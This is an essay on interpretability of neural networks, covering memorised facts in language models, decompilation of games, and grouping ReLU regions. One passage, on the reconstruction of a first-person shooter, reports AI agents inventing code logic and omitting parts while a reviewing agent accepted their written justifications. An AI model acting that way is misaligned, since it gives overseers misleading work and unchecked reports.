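Block roughly estimates that there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He is disputing a claim about what intelligence is, and he argues that a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. He therefore rejects the objection that an impossible machine proves little about real ones.

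In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the size of the table matters philosophically. A table of all conversations up to some length is finite, however large, so a computer could in principle use it to pass the Turing test. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass must therefore base their argument on the resources they would need. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), which discusses this argument, describes the table as a trade of memory for computation, since a machine with enough memory can keep computing to a minimum.

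Aaronson also discusses a reply to John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. According to the reply, Searle's argument is persuasive only because people picture something like a giant table. If the program were compact, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason in order to explain its small size. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to say that whether a machine has a mind depends on size.

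The objection about impossible tables seems right for explanation. Aaronson cites an upper bound of roughly 10^122 bits for any observable process, and even images of 8 by 8 pixels would need a table of 10^154 rows. Nobody will have the full table for an image classifier, so our intuitions about a person who had one deserve little weight. Region lists are a better test because some exist.

The argument from compactness also applies to the classifier. Its 12,255 weights and biases, at 32 bits each, take up about 392,000 bits. That is too few to store 10^1888 unrelated answers, so the answers must depend on one another, and the table omits that dependence.

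Even a compact process may be impossible to follow. Block describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It needs no giant table, because it solves the same equations again and again. But studying its calculations would be a hopeless way to find out why the person prefers Heraclitus to other philosophers.

### Fifteen hundred athletes

Some lookup tables are small enough to read. The closest real case comes from a 2023 study by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team of how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Using 1,500 athletes, the team traced the recall to five MLP layers with about 50,000 units in total. (MLP layers are the parts of a language model that process each position in the text separately, and their units are much like those in earlier sections.) Given an athlete's name,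 these layers reliably supplied the sport, but the team could not fully explain how.

They explain this failure by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A microfeature is specific to one example or a few closely related ones, such as being Michael Jordan. A macrofeature is common to many examples, such as having the first name George. Only macrofeatures can help with new examples, and only if they are relevant. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help in guessing Donovan Mitchell's team. The researchers call a task pure memorisation if known examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is.

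By this definition, pure memorisation has no relevant macrofeatures, because they would let someone guess facts they had not memorised. The network's intermediate results can therefore represent only irrelevant macrofeatures or mixtures of microfeatures. The team found one irrelevant macrofeature: the information that a first name is George is still present after the five layers, though it is little help in predicting the sport.

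As for the mixtures, one can write any unit exactly as a lookup table if the set of inputs is finite. A unit that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge computes

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

with one term per athlete, and the network's output is a sum of such tables. The same trick works for an image classifier on any fixed collection of images. There, however, a unit may also have a more useful description, such as "responds to a vertical edge on the left". For pure memorisation, Google DeepMind's team argue, the tables are the only interpretations available.

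With 50,000 units and 1,500 athletes, these tables hold 75 million numbers to account for 1,500 facts. A plain list of athletes and sports gives the same answers in 1,500 rows but leaves out the units. If the facts really are unrelated, nobody can improve much on that list as a description of what the network answers. The claim that tables are also the only way to explain how the units produce those answers is less secure.

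The team suggests that the units might be weak predictors whose outputs combine into a reliable answer, though they knew no efficient way to search through such hypotheses. They also admit that their task isn't quite pure, since the last part of a name alone allows a better guess than chance.

### Order in the storage

Since then, several groups have found that networks can store unrelated facts in an organised way. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer language models on invented facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject had up to 16 relations, like a birthplace or an occupation, with random answers. After training, each subject's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the model) held all of that subject's answers, added together. The MLP layer picked out the answer for the relation in the question.

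To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the MLP layer, drew new random facts and wrote them into the embeddings. Without any retraining, the model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. An MLP layer that had stored the old facts as a table could not have answered them. The layer therefore applies a general rule, selecting the answer to the relation in the question, even though the facts themselves follow no rule.

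The rule also accounts for the model's mistakes. When the embeddings were too small to hold everything, 78 to 84 percent of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, as if the model had given someone's occupation instead of their birthplace. If the errors were random, only 0.37 percent would be of this kind. A table of outputs would list these errors without explaining them.

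This weakens the claim that tables are the only interpretation, but it does not make the facts any shorter to describe. They are stored in the embeddings instead of the MLP layer, and each one still takes up its own space. For real language models, the evidence is also only correlational.

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLPs that can store almost any chosen set of facts. One part of the MLP turns each subject into a short code, and another expands the code into the answer. As the number of facts grows, the number of parameters these MLPs need grows at the same rate as in trained ones. When Dugan and colleagues replaced the MLP in a one-layer model with one storing different facts, the model gave the new facts accurately, and its error measure on other text rose by only about 3 percent. The researchers know exactly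 how these MLPs store facts, even though the facts are arbitrary, but trained networks may store them differently.

A network can even add something to the facts it memorises. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025) had models memorise which points are neighbours on a map of many separate paths leading out from a centre. They also taught the models the first step of 75 percent of the paths. Given the far end of a remaining path, the models could predict its first step with up to 100 percent accuracy on maps of up to 50,000 points. A model that stored only a table of neighbours would have to chain up to ten lookups to do this, which is very hard to learn.

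The models had instead placed points on the same path close together in their embeddings, even when they learned only single pairs of neighbours. No row of the table contains this arrangement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that the evidence for this kind of reasoning so far comes only from symbolic tasks.

Microfeatures can also be meaningful in themselves. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Qwen2.5-7B for single units tied to each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities. For 131 of these entities, reversing the unit's output impaired the model's recall of facts about that entity in particular. Reversing the unit for Barack Obama lowered a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

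The researchers also took questions the model could answer, replaced the name in each with an X, and switched on the unit for the missing name. The model then got 63 percent of the answers right, compared with 2 percent when they switched on another entity's unit. Some related entities share a unit, such as Japan and the Empire of Japan, or Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports similarly narrow parts for Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods in GPT-2 Small. But Yona and colleagues found much weaker effects in other model families, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that even where recall happens varies. In most GPT-type models, early MLP layers matter most, while in most Qwen models, early attention layers do.

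An explanation of one recalled fact can include both a general step and a lookup. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example in which a layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into "Michael Jordan" and then retrieves "plays basketball". The weights for the combining step define a pattern to detect, while the weights for the retrieval store information. Beckmann shows that one can read any matrix multiplication either way, so the numbers alone don't determine which is which.

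### When the table is all there is

If a model has memorised 1,500 unrelated facts, a person who knows all 1,500 has as full an explanation of its answers as there is. No principle connects the facts, so even someone who thinks of understanding as compression has nothing shorter to ask for. A list can therefore amount to understanding, but not when the task has general structure, such as the repeated folding of the tent map, because the table then omits the rule that generates its entries.

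A table doesn't show whether its rows follow a pattern. A reader who sees none in 1,500 rows may have missed one, and no general procedure can establish that a long list has no shorter description. Ravfogel and colleagues could be confident there was no pattern only because they had drawn the facts at random themselves.

This defence of tables also gives little support to region lists. If a ReLU network memorised the 1,500 athletes, at most 1,500 of its regions would contain an athlete's name. The others would contain only inputs that stand for no athlete, so the plain table would be the better description.

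### Rules with exceptions

Many tasks mix memorisation with general rules, which Google DeepMind's team call memorisation with rules of thumb. Their example is the English plural, where adding "s" usually works but can't produce "children". A complete table of plurals obscures the rule, and the rule alone produces "childs", so the best description is the rule plus a list of exceptions. The length of that list depends on which rules one has noticed. "Boxes" and "churches" look like exceptions until one sees that nouns ending in a hissing sound take "es".

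A trained network may contain a similar division. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, trained an image classifier on photographs, 10 percent of which had random labels that it could learn only by memorising. They then removed the components of the weights that matter least on average across many inputs. This removes components that serve a single memorised picture but keeps general mechanisms, because many inputs use them.

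| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their memorised label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

Beneath the memorised exceptions, the network evidently had a general way of classifying images that was right about most of the mislabelled ones too.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the division was less clear. After a similar edit, the model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original performance on logical reasoning, 74 to 86 percent on facts recalled from memory, and 3 to 16 percent on reciting memorised passages. Arithmetic fell to 66 to 74 percent, below factual recall, even though arithmetic follows simple rules and most facts don't. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or relied on a narrow mechanism for exact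 calculation. If it had memorised them, a table of sums would describe the model's arithmetic better than the rules of arithmetic do.

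## What do compiled programs show about exactness and comprehension?

Most software exists in two versions that do the same thing, but people can easily read only one. Programmers write source code, in which variables and functions have names such as `speed` or `draw_player`. A compiler translates the source into a binary, a long string of numbers that a processor carries out as instructions. The processor doesn't need the names, so the compiler normally drops them. It also drops most of the types, which record whether a number stands for a letter, a price or a position, and it may merge or rearrange pieces of code.

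Someone who has only a program's compiled binary has an exact description of it but may still have no idea how it works. In this case, unlike with a neural network, we know what is missing, because the source code exists or once did.

### Four lines and eleven instructions

Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, describes an attempt to recover the source of Snowboard Kids 2, a racing game from 1999. One small function looks like this in the programming language C, with two long automatic names shortened to `f` and `g`:

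```
void f(short *arg0) {
    if (*arg0 < 4) g(4);
    else g(*arg0);
}
```

The function looks up a number in memory. If the number is below 4, it passes 4 to another function, `g`, and otherwise it passes the number itself. The game's binary contains these instructions instead:

| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| `addiu sp, sp, -24` | Reserve 24 bytes of working memory |
| `sw ra, 16(sp)` | Save the place to return to afterwards |
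| `lh a0, 0(a0)` | Fetch the number |
| `slti v0, a0, 4` | Set v0 to 1 if the number is below 4, otherwise to 0 |
| `bnel v0, zero, L` | If v0 is 1, do the next instruction and go to L; otherwise skip it |
| `addiu a0, zero, 4` | Replace the number with 4 |
| `L: jal g` | Call g |
| `nop` | Do nothing |
| `lw ra, 16(sp)` | Recover the place to return to |
| `jr ra` | Return |
| `addiu sp, sp, 24` | Release the working memory |

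Even this listing is written for human readers, since the binary stores the first instruction as the number 27BDFFE8. The compiler also merged the C code's two calls to `g` into one.

Neither version shows what the number is for, and Lewis asks why the game needs a minimum of four. If the original programmer had named the function `set_volume`, anyone could see that the music never gets quieter than level 4. (The real purpose may be quite different.)

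The function has two paths, one for numbers below 4 and one for the rest. It passes on max(number, 4), which equals 4 + ReLU(number − 4). This piece of a snowboarding game therefore branches the same way as a hidden unit in a ReLU network.

### Weights as a binary, regions as paths

Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a binary. The network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and the outputs of its units to the contents of memory. Olah argues that people can work out what a program does with an astronomical number of possible inputs because its code is a "non-exponential description" of its behaviour. The weights are also a finite description, and Olah hopes that people can learn to read them the same way.

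*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) translates a ReLU network into an ordinary program by turning each unit into an if-statement, much as Aytekin turned units into the questions of a decision tree. Each activation pattern is then one path through the program, so the region list corresponds to a list of paths. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) draws the same parallel.

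Symbolic execution, a standard way to analyse programs, runs a program on symbols such as x instead of numbers. For each path, it records the conditions for taking that path and the formula for the result. For a ReLU network, the conditions are the inequalities that define a region, and the formula is the affine map on that region. A region list is therefore a list of every path through the program, with all the if-statements resolved.

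A program with 30 independent if-statements has 2^30 paths, or about 1.07 billion. Suppose a hotel's billing program starts with the room price and has 30 lines such as `if (parking) total += 15`. A list of its paths has one row for every combination of extras. Each row is simpler than the program because it contains only a sum. But to work out what parking costs, a reader has to find two rows that differ only in parking and subtract one total from the other. If the hotel raises the price of parking, the programmer edits one line of the program, but over half a billion rows of the list change.

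The binary still has each price in one place, but it is hard to read because it has no names. A typical line might amount to "if byte 17 is not zero, add 15". The reader can see that something costs 15 but not that it is parking. A path list made from this binary also lacks names, and it repeats the prices in millions of rows. Comparing a region list with compiled code therefore makes the region list seem easier to understand than it is.

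The 30-unit character classifier also becomes a program with 30 if-statements, and inputs can take more than a hundred million different paths through it. Most ordinary programs are even harder to describe path by path, because they contain loops that can run any number of times and so may have infinitely many paths.

A single path can still be useful. Gopinath and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of ten units to recognise handwritten digits, and followed the path for one image of a 3. The 39 pixels with the most influence in that path's formula traced the shape of the digit. The method also found a pixel that changed the network's answer to 8 when turned black, without changing the activation pattern. That pixel ranked 21st in influence, whereas checking the pixels in reading order would have taken 346 attempts. This analysis did not require listing the other paths,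 but it does not explain how the network recognises a 3 in general.

### A complete record of a working chip

Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a computer chip as if it were a brain in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They chose the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had already used photographs of the silicon to work out how the chip's 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect. A simulator based on this wiring diagram reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which comes to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

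Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then applied popular neuroscience methods to the data.

| Method | What it found | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games, which leaves 385 that stopped one or two | No transistor is specialised for a game; each belongs to some simple part, such as an adder |
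| Comparing activity with screen brightness | A few transistors closely followed the brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging the activity in each area | Rhythms like those in brains | They were by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one area's activity from another's past | Some real influences between parts | It also missed a real influence and reported a false one |
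| Summarising all activity in six signals | Matches with the chip's clock and with its switching between reading and writing | This gives little idea of how the chip processes information |

The explanation they hoped to recover is short. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the circuit that adds two stored numbers. Then the chip fetches the next instruction. Electrical engineering students routinely learn this, but none of the analyses came close to revealing it.

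The study divided neuroscientists. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at a workshop said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and they have no separate software to swap out.

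Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that the recordings covered ten seconds during which nobody was playing. But they argue that even with a complete record of a whole game and better analysis, researchers would have had no way to choose among endless patterns in the data. Krakauer and colleagues would start from what the chip has to accomplish, such as moving figures around the screen, keeping score and responding to the joystick, and then ask how it does so. This is close to Marr's view that one should understand the task before the hardware.

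That is a criticism of the experiment, but it also supports the claim that complete data can leave people without understanding. Jonas and Kording also admit that their tests were not ideal. Removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and someone who understood binary numbers well might have been able to find an adder. The wiring diagram therefore had some use, but the standard methods didn't supply the concepts needed to make sense of it.

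The study is a weaker analogy for trained networks than it may seem. In Olah's comparison, the chip corresponds to a network's architecture, which its builders already understand, and the game's code corresponds to the weights. Jonas and Kording were trying to work out the processor's design rather than the rules of Donkey Kong. They also had no equivalent of a region list, which would have to cover every possible state of the chip. Their data covered only the states that occurred while three games were loading.

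### Exact source code that nobody can read

People who reconstruct old video games start from the game's own binary, so their work is closer to the problem of reading weights. Many of them practise matching decompilation, which means writing source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes. This standard is stricter than the one for a region list, which only has to give the same outputs as the network.

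Even so, Lewis calls matching the bytes "only the first step". The next is to find out what each function is for, by naming things and studying the code that calls it. Lewis points out that pasting the machine instructions into a C file would produce a perfect match without making the game any easier to understand.

Less extreme versions of this do happen. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, a post from late 2025, Lewis describes leaving the language model Claude to decompile functions unattended, sometimes for more than eight hours. Three weeks of this produced more progress than the previous three months. But the code was often rough, with tangled jumps and awkward temporary variables. For people who want to understand or modify a game, Lewis writes, "byte-perfect but ugly matches don't buy us much over the original assembly". Lewis expects more of the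 future work to be cleaning up and documenting what the models produce.

By October 2026 AI was doing the matching so quickly that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers shared tools and followed each other's progress, announced it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the task suits AI agents because they can check their own work. An agent compiles its attempt and checks whether the bytes match the original, and it can repeat this for hours without a person. The article adds that many recent successes built on five or six years of volunteer work.

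*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes what happened when AI agents tried to reconstruct a first-person shooter without such a check. After a month, four agents had covered about 80 percent of the game. Their version started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was "extremely readable", but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, left out other parts, and replaced simple memory reads with far slower searches. One of the four was supposed to review the others' work, but it accepted the justifications they had written in their comments. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each function did the same as the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* later reported that 83 percent of the functions matched byte for byte.

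Lewis's code was exact but hard to read, and Heumann's was easy to read but wrong. An automatic comparison of bytes can catch errors like Heumann's, but it can't detect whether code is hard to understand. If someone renamed `speed` to `colour` throughout a game's source, the compiler would produce the same binary and the test would still pass.

### What names add

A good name summarises how the rest of the program uses a value, so names can be right or wrong even though a wrong name doesn't change the binary. In Olah's example, the line `y = x + 5` means very little until we know what x and y are, which we learn from the other places where the program uses them. Once someone has worked this out and recorded it in a name, later readers don't have to repeat the work.

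The names for a program's values also usually come from outside the program. A reader can connect a number in memory with the speed of a snowboard because they have seen snowboards move on the screen. In a network that classifies images, we likewise know that the inputs are pixels and the outputs stand for labels such as "coat", but the values in between have no names.

A reverse engineer also has to decide which pieces of memory belong together before naming anything. This is often easy in ordinary programs, where most bytes represent one thing, but harder in neural networks, where many units respond to several unrelated things. Olah thinks dividing a network's activity into parts that can be understood separately matters more than dividing the network into modules. A program written as one giant function might be hard to follow, but Olah finds the idea of a program without coherent variables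 "terrifying".

A region list doesn't help with this division, because its activation patterns treat every unit as a separate switch, whether or not single units are the right things to name. The character classifier's weights and typical activity would be a better starting point for naming its parts than a hundred million combinations of 30 switches.

Encounter wrote that recent AI models had become much better at cross-referencing leftover symbols and writing natural code, given enough guidance. They may well get good at naming too, but comparing bytes won't show whether the names are right.

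### A program that nobody wrote

Reverse engineers can expect to recover readable source code for a game because somebody once wrote it. The programmers thought in terms of players, tracks and scores, and the binary still shows traces of how they organised the game. To choose between possible versions of a function, Lewis asks what a developer of the period would plausibly have written, and finds this surprisingly effective. It also helps that only a few compilers were in use at the time.

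Unlike a compiled program, a trained network wasn't translated from readable source code. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah notes that networks can do things, such as classifying images, that no human knows how to program directly. If nobody could have written the source code, we can't assume that a version in familiar concepts exists.

The easy definition of a feature is a meaningful property of the input that people can put into words. Olah finds this unsatisfactory because it excludes features that humans don't understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also mentions a broad definition that includes features people can't interpret. A perfect decompiler for networks might therefore produce a tidy program full of variables that nobody can name.

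This is a serious objection to expecting the success of game decompilation to carry over to networks, but it isn't decisive. People can sometimes describe a system in simple terms even though nobody designed it that way. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, which takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge, analyses a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly's head is pointing. It describes the circuit as a ring attractor, in which a patch of activity moves around a ring of cells as the fly turns. However, the model's connection strengths were optimised to produce this behaviour. The result therefore shows that the wiring could work as a ring attractor, but not that the fly's own connection strengths make it work that way.

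The lack of a designer might even make a neural network easier to understand. In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, the neuroscientist vigji points out that engineers deliberately keep a computer's hardware separate from its software. The same transistors can run any game, so there is no reason for a transistor's activity to correspond to anything in Donkey Kong. Training instead adjusts a whole network towards better outputs, which may tie its inner parts more closely to the things it deals with. This would explain why researchers using similar methods have found many units with recognisable meanings in networks but learned so little from the chip. Vigji doesn't regard these findings as a thorough understanding of either networks or brains, and suspects that the two are about equally hard to understand.

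The hotel's binary was easier to work with than its path list, even without names, because each price appeared only once in the binary. That would still be true if the binary had come about by accident instead of being written by a programmer. So a region list could leave out something a person could have understood, even if the network has no readable source.

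## Can regions be grouped into units that mean something?

Nobody can give a meaning to each of a hundred million regions, but that may not be necessary if the regions fall into groups. Perhaps the regions that contain pictures of dogs lie close together and have similar formulas, so a reader could treat them as one unit called "dog". Black and colleagues made the most serious attempt to develop this idea, which they call the polytope lens after the shape of the regions.

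### Why not name the units?

Units are the obvious things to name in a network, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

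A popular alternative is to label directions with the features they represent. A layer's outputs form a list of numbers, or vector, and a direction is a fixed set of proportions between them, such as one unit's output being twice another's. The vector's length then shows how strongly the feature is present.

Doubling a vector in a hidden layer of a ReLU network can change its features as well as strengthen them, because the longer vector can switch units in later layers on or off. When Black and colleagues scaled up the vector for a picture of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within certain limits, and the researchers hoped that region boundaries would show where those limits are.

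### Similar patterns, similar formulas

The polytope lens usually starts at a hidden layer instead of the network's input. The units from that layer onwards divide the space of possible vectors into regions, each with its own activation pattern and affine map. One late layer of InceptionV1 takes in 40,768 numbers, so nobody could list its regions. But a program can easily find the patterns for two images and count the digits that differ.

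Neighbouring regions usually differ in only one digit, so their formulas should be similar. The differences build up as more boundaries are crossed, so the number of differing digits is a rough guide to how different two formulas are. Black and colleagues therefore propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar formulas.

For this argument, they assume that no unit has unusually large weights. Suppose raising an input by 1 raises a unit's total by 3, and each increase of 1 in the unit's output raises the network's output by 100. Switching this unit on adds 300 to the input's coefficient, although only one digit of the pattern changes.

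Depth can cause the same problem without large weights. In the tent-map network with twenty folds, no weight is larger than 4 in size, but regions whose patterns differ in one digit always have opposite slopes, 1,048,576 and −1,048,576, and regions whose patterns differ in two digits always have the same slope. Grouping these regions by similar patterns would put regions with opposite slopes together. Black and colleagues claim only that similar patterns have similar formulas on average, and trained networks are probably much less extreme, but this has to be checked for each network.

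### Three predictions

If groups of regions are the real units of meaning, a polysemantic direction should pass through several groups that each have one meaning. Black and colleagues looked for such groups by running images through InceptionV1 and text through GPT-2 small, then clustering similar vectors from the hidden layers. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA letters or an emotional state.

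They also clustered activation patterns from GPT-2 small, which leave out how strongly each unit responds. GPT-2 has smooth units, so its patterns don't mark exact regions. These clusters made sense too. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and clusters in later layers contained decimal points, references to figures and tables, or words for patients in medical trials.

This is weaker evidence for regions than it seems, because the vectors already formed meaningful clusters without any patterns. The result may show only that the models give similar inputs similar vectors. As one reader pointed out online when the paper appeared, a much more striking finding would be a single polysemantic direction that splits into meaningful groups along its length.

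Another experiment supported treating directions as the units of meaning. Black and colleagues used a standard method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small. A strong version of their view implies that even these directions might change meaning from region to region, but they mostly kept a single meaning.

The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, the researchers counted the digits in which the patterns differed. They divided this count by the distance between the vectors, because images of different classes also tend to be further apart. In InceptionV1, the density was higher between classes (p = 3.8 × 10^−46). An untrained network showed no such effect.

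But the effect was small, despite the tiny p-value. For a given distance, there were nearly as many boundaries between two images of the same class as between images of different classes. The gap widened in later layers. This makes sense because two photos of dogs may have few lines and curves in common, but both contain fur, a face and a tail.

Black and colleagues predicted that if they scaled a vector up or down, the network's answer would change where boundaries were dense. They found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the original vector and zero. It appeared in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in untrained networks. But when they scaled vectors up, the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse. They conclude that dense boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

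The network's answer can change without the vector crossing a region boundary. Suppose that within one region the score for "cougar" is x + 3 and the score for "cheetah" is 2x. At x = 1 the scores are 4 and 2, so the answer is "cougar". At x = 4 they are 7 and 8, so the answer is "cheetah".

### A duck on a sunny day

The polytope lens accounts for the units' switching, which a simple theory of directions leaves out. But its directions are valid only locally, instead of meaning the same thing everywhere. Black and colleagues write that they are "not sure" whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

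The more complete description that clusters give has not yielded separate features, partly because each vector can belong to only one cluster. Suppose an image can have any combination of 20 independent properties, such as being sunny or containing a duck. Covering all the combinations would take up to 2^20 clusters, about a million, but only 20 directions, one for each property.

Another reader asked how regions could help to find what photos of sunny days have in common and add it to a photo of a duck. One can do this with directions by adding two vectors. To do it with patterns, one might look for a set of switches that sunny photos share and set them the same way for the duck. Black and colleagues suggest looking for this kind of structure in future work, but they expect such sets of switches to interact, so combining them may not be as simple as adding vectors.

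They also sketch a description in terms of "representational flow", which would record which distant groups a layer brings together, such as two very different photos of cats, and which nearby groups it separates. This might describe how a network changes its representations from layer to layer, but someone would still have to find the groups.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised the objection described in the first section, that even a random ReLU network works by manipulating regions. The experiments partly answer it. The dense shell and the difference between classes appeared only in trained networks, so the arrangement of the regions does depend on what a network has learned.

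Nanda also argued that directions can be the right units even though networks aren't linear. The nonlinear step between two layers can turn meaningful directions into new meaningful ones. For example, suppose a is 1 if a picture shows wheels and 0 otherwise, and b is defined the same way for windows. Then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 if the picture shows both and 0 otherwise, which no affine function of a and b equals. The result might be a new feature, "car". A person can follow this step without knowing which of the network's many regions the picture is in.

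Language models pose a further problem because they usually rescale their vectors before each layer processes them. Rescaling preserves a vector's direction but could move it into another region. Black and colleagues agreed that this might favour directions, but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. For instance, if every boundary passes through the origin, rescaling can't move a vector across one. This is true of the six-unit network from the first section, whose biases are all zero. Doubling the input (2, 5) to (4, 10) keeps it in the same wedge and doubles the output from −2 to −4.

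### Density and curvature

In *On polytopes*, Vaintrob finds averages over many regions more useful than the details of single ones. A ReLU network's output bends only at region boundaries, so the network needs many boundaries wherever the function it approximates curves sharply. Vaintrob therefore treats the density of regions as a rough measure of curvature, and thinks this explains the successful uses of regions so far.

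In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a network with two inputs to output a wavy function on one half of the plane and zero on the other. Most of the regions ended up in the wavy half.

Their main experiments track region density during training. From each data point, they took a small step each way along 25 random directions at right angles to each other, which gave 50 nearby points. They counted the units that were on for some of these points and off for others, since the boundaries of those units must pass near the data point.

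In most of their networks, the density around the data fell at first, rose while the network learned to fit its training examples, and fell again long afterwards. Two-dimensional slices showed that in this last phase the region boundaries gathered around the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another. This left larger regions around the data. The networks also became better at resisting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. In a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, both changes began after about 10,000 training steps.

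Vaintrob explains this with small magnets glued to a loose trampoline. A large magnet underneath pulls some of them down and pushes others up, and neighbouring magnets mostly go the same way. At first each magnet makes its own bump or dent, so the surface curves most around the magnets. As the tension spreads, the bumps merge into flat plateaus, and only their edges are still sharply curved. The magnets correspond to training examples and the plateaus to classes.

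The analogy fits the results well. If it is right, late training also makes grouping easier, because it leaves fewer regions near the data and so fewer formulas to group there. Humayun and colleagues make a similar point about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. Each region has its own circuit of active units, so the number of different circuits near the data drops sharply towards the end of training.

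The pattern has exceptions, despite the word "always" in the title. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the totals of units during training, prevented or greatly delayed the late gain in resistance to adversarial examples. In a network trained with it on the full ImageNet collection, density around the data kept rising. Humayun and colleagues show mathematically that the technique moves boundaries towards the training data. The version of InceptionV1 that Black and colleagues used has batch normalisation, which may help explain why they found such a small difference between classes. It remains unclear why the boundaries move so late in training.

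A more serious problem for the curvature reading is that bends differ in size. A hundred bends that each raise the slope by 0.01 raise it as much in total as one bend that raises it by 1. Gamba and colleagues tested how well the number of regions predicts curvature on 1,024 paths close to training photographs. The rank correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and its training. It would be 1 if paths with more regions always departed further from a straight line.

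Gamba and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with wrong labels, which forces a network to learn a more complicated function. As the share of wrong labels grew, the number of regions rose in one type of network and fell in another. This is strong evidence that the density of regions is not a reliable measure of curvature in general. Density may still detect large differences in curvature, since Gamba and colleagues stayed close to training images, while Humayun and colleagues compared the area around training images with the decision boundary.

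Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a result compatible with both studies. They define density as an average over small random changes to the biases, and show that it limits how much the network's output can vary over the data. Low density around the data therefore keeps the output steady there, which may explain why the networks became harder to fool. Where density is high, the output can vary a lot but doesn't have to.

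Researchers have also extended region counts to smooth networks. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) discusses one such measure, the Linear Mapping Number, which works with any kind of unit. Unlike traditional measures such as the overall size of the weights, it can track grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Vaintrob considers the Linear Mapping Number the best available measure of density.

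### Detecting toxic text

Region statistics can also be useful in practice. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) computes seven statistics for each layer of the language model Llama 2 7B as it reads a text. Four describe the share of units that are on, and three describe how close the text's vectors come to a region boundary. (The relevant layers have no biases, so all their boundaries pass through the origin, as in the six-unit network.)

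Using the resulting 224 numbers per text, a linear classifier could tell toxic texts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.992. The researchers made some of the toxic texts by inserting a toxic sentence at random into a harmless document, so the classifier may partly have detected sentences that were out of place. But the same statistics also gave an AUC of 0.999 on a public test of Wikipedia comments, compared with 0.989 for the best previous entry.

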